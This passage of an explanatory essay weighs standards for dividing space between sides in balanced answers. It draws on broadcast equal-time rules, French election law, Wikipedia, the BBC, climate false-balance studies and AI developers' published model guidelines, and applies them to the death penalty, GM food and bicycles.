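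People on each side should judge only the description of their own side. Stray and colleagues' results on abortion suggest that some readers dislike seeing the other side included at all. If each side could reject the whole answer, both might reject any answer that treated the other fairly. People on the same side also disagree about which argument is best. The standard sets a minimum for each side, because it can show that a description is too thin to be fair, but it doesn't set a ratio between them.

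### When one side takes longer to explain

Equal length suits cases that take about the same number of words to make, but sometimes one side needs more. A supporter of rent control might say in eight words, "A cap protects tenants from sudden rent rises," and most readers see at once how it works. An opponent might need 24: "A cap lowers the return on building flats, so developers may build fewer, and people looking for a home later may find less choice." An eight-word version might be "A cap discourages building and hurts future tenants," which doesn't explain how the cap does either.

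Another argument against equal length is that the burden of proof falls on whoever challenges an accepted belief, so the challenge needs more words than the belief itself. Someone who says that dinosaurs are extinct doesn't normally have to defend the statement, but someone who denies it does. Allocating space in proportion to support or evidence would do the opposite and give the challenger less space.

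The claim that one side is more complicated can excuse almost any imbalance. A model that preferred one side would probably explain it more fully, and the extra length could look necessary. A researcher could distinguish preference from complexity by asking supporters of each side to write the shortest statement of their case that they would accept, with the same maximum length for both so that nobody gains by padding. If one side needed 60 words and the other 90, a neutral answer would give them 40% and 60% of the space. An answer with 75 words for each would leave the second side 15 words short.

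Complexity should also mainly affect how many words each argument needs, and it gives no obvious reason to leave out the other side's arguments. The models that Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan tested included more libertarian than authoritarian arguments and gave them more words, so complexity is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

### Equal time in elections

Under section 315 of the US Communications Act of 1934, a radio or television station that lets one candidate use its airtime must offer "equal opportunities" to the other candidates for the same office. Donald Trump hosted the comedy programme *Saturday Night Live* in November 2015, when he was seeking the Republican nomination, and NBC reported that he had appeared for 12 minutes and 5 seconds. Four of his rivals then got free time on some NBC stations.

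The equal-time rule applies to candidates, not to the two sides of an issue. In 1959 Congress exempted newscasts, news interviews, live coverage of news events and some documentaries. A station can therefore give one candidate far more time on its evening news than another without breaking the rule.

The Federal Communications Commission had a separate policy for issues, the fairness doctrine, from 1949 to 1987. It required stations to cover controversial public issues and give a reasonable opportunity for contrasting views, but not equal time. US regulators thus applied strict equality to candidates, who were easy to identify because their names were on a list, and a looser standard to issues, where stations had to work out for themselves what the sides were.

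In presidential elections, France first applies proportion and then equality. Before the official campaign, broadcasters must treat candidates fairly in light of their past results, their standing in the polls and how active their campaigns are. During the official campaign, which begins about two weeks before the first round, every candidate must get equal speaking time.

In France's 2022 presidential election, equal treatment entitled each of the twelve candidates to about 8% of the speaking time. If time had instead followed the first-round vote, Emmanuel Macron, who won 27.85%, would have had about 50 times as much as Nathalie Arthaud, who won 0.56%. The case for equality is strongest just before people vote, when newcomers need to be heard and past support is a poor guide to what voters might decide. Earlier in the year, when dozens of people may be thinking of standing, equality would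 be hard to apply.

Before a 2016 reform, the period of strict equality was longer, and broadcasters complained that it pushed them to cut political programmes. Similarly, if a developer penalised every difference in length, a language model could avoid the penalty by giving each side one vague sentence.

French regulators also had to decide what counts as a candidate's time. Speaking time covers what candidates and their supporters say. Airtime is wider and also includes reports about the candidate, unless they are clearly unfavourable. Anyone measuring the space an AI model gives each side faces the same problem when an answer raises an argument only to rebut it, and must decide whether that text counts for the side that makes the argument.

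### Due weight at Wikipedia and the BBC

Wikipedia's neutrality policy rejects equal space as a general rule. Articles should represent the significant views in reliable published sources "in proportion to the prominence of each viewpoint in those sources". Editors should judge prominence by the sources, not by how many editors or members of the public hold the view. They can usually leave out the views of tiny minorities. For example, the article on the Earth doesn't discuss modern believers in a flat Earth.

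The policy also lists "quantity of text" among the ways an article can give a view too much weight, along with depth of detail, prominent placement and how statements are juxtaposed. These are roughly the things researchers now measure in model answers. A minority view can get more space in an article about that view, so the right division depends on the article's subject.

The weak point is the choice of sources. If editors exclude a side's publications as unreliable, that side gets less of the article, however many people those publications reach. Editors have to argue about sources in public, on each article's discussion page. These arguments are slow and sometimes bitter, but readers can see who decided and why.

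The BBC's standard leaves more to judgement. Its 2019 editorial guidelines require "due" impartiality, meaning it must be "adequate and appropriate to the output", given the subject and what the audience expects. Under the guidelines, this usually involves more than a simple balance between opposing views, and minority views need not get the same weight as the prevailing consensus. The BBC does not time each side's coverage outside elections, and even during elections it considers past and current support for each party.

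Broad wording did not prevent mistakes. In a 2011 review for the BBC's governing body, the geneticist Steve Jones praised most of the broadcaster's science coverage but criticised it for applying impartiality too rigidly and giving marginal opinions too much attention. In 2017 the BBC radio programme *Today* interviewed Nigel Lawson, a former finance minister, who wrongly claimed that average world temperatures had fallen slightly over the previous decade. The regulator, Ofcom, ruled the following year that the programme had broken its accuracy rules. The main fault was that the presenter didn't challenge the false claim, and halving Lawson's time would not have fixed that.

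### False balance in climate reporting

The best-known measurement of false balance is *Balance as Bias* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2004). They found 3,543 articles on global warming published from 1988 to 2002 in the New York Times, the Washington Post, the Los Angeles Times and the Wall Street Journal, and classified how a random sample of 636 treated the human contribution to warming.

| Treatment of the human contribution | Share of articles |
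|---|---|
| Roughly equal attention to a human contribution and to purely natural causes | 52.65% |
| Both views, with emphasis on the human contribution | 35.29% |
| Emphasis on doubts about a human contribution | 6.18% |
| Only the human contribution | 5.88% |

The percentages match counts of 179, 120, 21 and 20 articles, or 340 in total, so they seem to describe the part of the sample that discussed causes. With that many articles, the 52.65% has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. Boykoff and Boykoff compared the coverage with the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and concluded that journalists' habit of balancing opposing views had biased it against the scientific consensus.

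One objection is that an evenly divided article was much easier to defend in 1990 than in 2002, and a single percentage for the whole period does not show this change. In 1990 the IPCC wrote that the warming so far was about as large as natural variability. By 2001 it judged that greenhouse gases had probably caused most of the warming of the previous 50 years.

It is also unclear what "attention" means, because the researchers classified whole articles and didn't publish each side's share of the words. An article could quote a sceptic at length and then explain why climate scientists disagreed. Brüggemann and Engesser (2017), in *Beyond False Balance*, found that journalists in five countries still gave room to people who denied the consensus, but mostly to criticise or contextualise their claims, which a count of space alone would miss.

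The finding is also old. Boykoff repeated the analysis in *Flogging a Dead Norm?* (2007) and found that in 2005 and 2006, US newspapers no longer differed significantly from the scientific consensus on this point. McAllister and colleagues examined 4,856 articles from newspapers in five countries between 2005 and 2019 in *Balance as Bias, Resolute on the Retreat?* (2021), and judged about 90% accurate. Although the 2004 study is good evidence that even-handed reporting can misrepresent a science, we can't infer much from it about how newspapers cover climate change now, or how a chatbot would.

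In an experiment, Koehler (2016) showed some participants only how many experts were on each side of various questions, and showed others the same numbers plus one comment from each side. The second group distinguished less clearly between questions on which experts largely agreed and questions on which they were divided. This suggests that when an AI model gives each side a paragraph of equal length, adding a sentence on the real balance of expert opinion may not fully correct the impression of an even split.

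### What AI developers ask of their models

The clearest published rule for a chatbot is in the Model Spec, OpenAI's description of how its models should behave. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) wrote that on topics with several perspectives, a model should make the best case for every view and "allocate attention proportionately to their level of acceptance and evidential support". The sentence doesn't mention length, and "attention" could mean the number of words, the number of arguments or how prominent they are.

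The rule also uses two standards, acceptance and evidence, which can conflict because a widely accepted position may have little evidence behind it. OpenAI didn't specify whose acceptance counts or how to combine the two standards when they conflict.

Three of the worked examples in the same part of the Spec give the two sides different numbers of words. The approved answer on whether to raise taxes on the wealthy has 54 words in favour and 64 against, not counting the neutral closing sentence. One of the approved answers on affirmative action gives supporters 19 words and critics 22. The approved answer on whether to adopt a dog or buy one from a breeder has a 36-word paragraph on adoption and a 45-word paragraph on breeders.

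All three are close to equal, with the larger share between 54% and 56%. Polls usually find that most Americans favour higher taxes on the rich, so dividing the space by public acceptance would have given supporters of the tax more than the 46% they get. OpenAI's examples suggest that it had roughly equal space in mind for ordinary disputes, though its rule is to divide space proportionally.

The dog example also shows why it matters which option the words support. The adoption paragraph includes nine words on how a shelter dog may be less predictable, and the breeder paragraph includes five on how breeders can cost more. If each drawback counts for the other option, the split is 32 words for adoption and 49 for breeders, or 40% and 60%. The rejected answer gives only reasons to adopt, but the comment beside it criticizes its moralistic tone and doesn't mention the missing side.

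OpenAI prohibited steering users through "selective emphasis or omission of certain viewpoints", but it also limited how far balance should go. It wanted the model to answer directly, without "false neutrality", when no valid opposing view exists, such as on whether tall people should be allowed to play sports. It also wanted the model to state clearly that slavery and genocide are wrong. Users and developers could override the balanced default, for instance by having the model argue against affirmative action.

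OpenAI has revised the document several times since then, including in December 2025 and August 2026 (OpenAI, *Model Release Notes*, 2026). The latest revision, of 29 October 2026, arranges the guidance around five values. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the company adjusted some defaults and retired much of its detailed style guidance. One of the five values is human agency, which includes strengthening people's ability to understand and choose for themselves. This value is a good reason to include the best arguments on each side, but it doesn't determine how long each should be.

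Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new version "philosophically and practically similar" to an earlier one. That judgement covers the whole document, so the wording of the 2025 sentence about attention may still have changed. Anyone auditing a current OpenAI model against that sentence would first need to check it against the October 2026 text. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't show how a model should handle difficult cases. The 2025 examples about balance have a similar gap. They include near-equal answers to open disputes and a plain yes to a question about tall people, but none covers a question where one side has most of the evidence and the other still has a serious argument.

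Anthropic's published principles have become more specific about how well each side should be described, but not about how much space it should get. In a set of principles for training a model, Anthropic (2023) included a preference for "balanced and objective information that reflects all sides of a situation", which requires only that each side be included. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character and values the company wants Claude to have, Anthropic says Claude should offer balanced information on contested questions, be able to state the case for views it doesn't hold in terms their supporters would endorse, and avoid false balance where the evidence is clear. This combines the standard of fair description with the standard of evidence, but sets no ratio for either.

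The US government's requirement comes from the July 2025 executive order on "woke" AI, which covers language models that federal agencies buy. Its two principles are that models must be truthful and acknowledge uncertainty when someone asks for facts or analysis, and that they must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that don't manipulate answers in favour of ideological dogmas. Neither mentions length or defines neutrality as equal space, so a model could comply whether it gave both parties' policies the same number of words or gave more room to the better-supported claim.

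The order is therefore a weak guide for measurement, but it has consequences that the companies' documents lack. An agency can end a contract if a supplier doesn't comply, so agency officials would have to decide whether a lopsided answer was partisan or accurate.

### Three questions

The standards are easier to compare on particular questions, so the table shows how each would apply to an answer with 200 words of argument. The bicycle sales figures are invented.

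| Standard | Should the US keep the death penalty? | Is genetically modified food safe to eat? | Ordinary or electric bicycle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal space | 100 for, 100 against | 100 safe, 100 unsafe | 100 each |
| Public support | 110 for, 90 against | 79 safe, 121 unsafe | 150 ordinary, 50 electric, if sales are 3 to 1 |
| Evidence | No overall ratio | Mostly safe | Depends on test results |
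| Mirrored requests | Equally good essays | Equal help, same facts | Same advice whichever comes first |
| Accepted description | Each camp checks its own case | Critics check their objections | Owners check the account of their bicycle |

American opinion on the death penalty was close to evenly divided in 2024, so dividing space by public support would have given each side nearly the same amount as dividing it equally. Equal space is still the better rule, because it wouldn't have changed with the polls. It would also suit a user who wants to understand both sides in a country where almost everyone is on the same one.

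Part of the dispute over capital punishment is factual. A 2012 report by the National Research Council concluded that existing studies don't show whether capital punishment raises, lowers or has no effect on the murder rate. If evidence is the standard, an answer shouldn't present either side's claim about deterrence as fact. That affects the wording more than the length, and the arguments about retribution and the value of life can still get equal space.

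The standards give very different results on the safety of genetically modified food. A Pew Research Center survey published in 2015 found that 37% of American adults thought such food was safe to eat and 57% thought it unsafe. Among scientists who belonged to the American Association for the Advancement of Science, 88% thought it safe and 11% unsafe. If a 200-word summary were divided in proportion to these views, leaving out people who gave neither answer, the case for safety would get 79 words based on the public's views and 178 based on the scientists'. A model that tried to follow both acceptance and evidence would have to choose whose acceptance to count.

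The evidence should decide the main answer here. Equal columns headed "safe" and "unsafe" would suggest a scientific division that doesn't exist, and following public opinion would be worse. But there are reasons to keep a short account of the objections. Someone worried about long-term effects needs to see that worry stated correctly before a reply can help. A little visible dissent can also make a consensus more credible, because it suggests experts were free to disagree.

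The right standard depends on the question. "Should shops have to label genetically modified food?" is partly about consumers' right to know and the cost to producers. People who accept that the food is safe can still disagree about labels, so equal space is reasonable again. A good answer might cover safety in one plain sentence, then divide the rest evenly between the case for labels and the case against.

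A comparison of the bicycles should be judged by whether it gives the buyer the information needed to choose, since neither product has a claim to equal treatment in the way that a candidate or a group of citizens might. An electric bicycle may take longer to describe because the buyer has to know about its range, charging and weight. Much of that extra text could be about drawbacks, so a larger share of the words wouldn't show that the answer favoured the electric bicycle.

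Popularity is a particularly bad guide when comparing products. The best-selling product tends to have the most reviews and articles, so an answer that followed the volume of text would help established products stay ahead of new ones. The mirrored test is more useful. Someone with a hilly seven-kilometre commute should get the same advice whether they ask if an electric bicycle is better than an ordinary one or if an ordinary one is better than an electric one. A table with the same rows for each product also makes sense, provided the rows cover what the buyer cares about and don't come from one maker's advertisement.

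### Who decides

Every standard depends on someone's judgment, whether to list the sides for equal space or to choose the population for proportional space. The food example shows that the choice of population can reverse the result. A developer could rely on scientific academies or systematic reviews to judge evidence, and on testers who don't earn money from sales to judge products. Manufacturers would be poor judges of descriptions of their own products because they have a reason to reject accurate accounts of faults.

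In ordinary use, the model makes these judgements as it writes. A Wikipedia reader can open the discussion page, a French candidate can check the regulator's published speaking times, and a British listener can complain to the BBC and then to Ofcom. A chatbot's user normally sees only the finished answer and can't tell whether one side is shorter because its evidence is weak, its case is simple or the model left out relevant material.

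Developers could make this easier to check by having the model explain why whenever it deliberately gives one side much more space. For the food question, it could write that major scientific bodies consider the approved products safe, so it kept the objections brief. A reader could then dispute the claim about the scientific bodies, which is easier than arguing over whether 20 or 100 words would have been fair.
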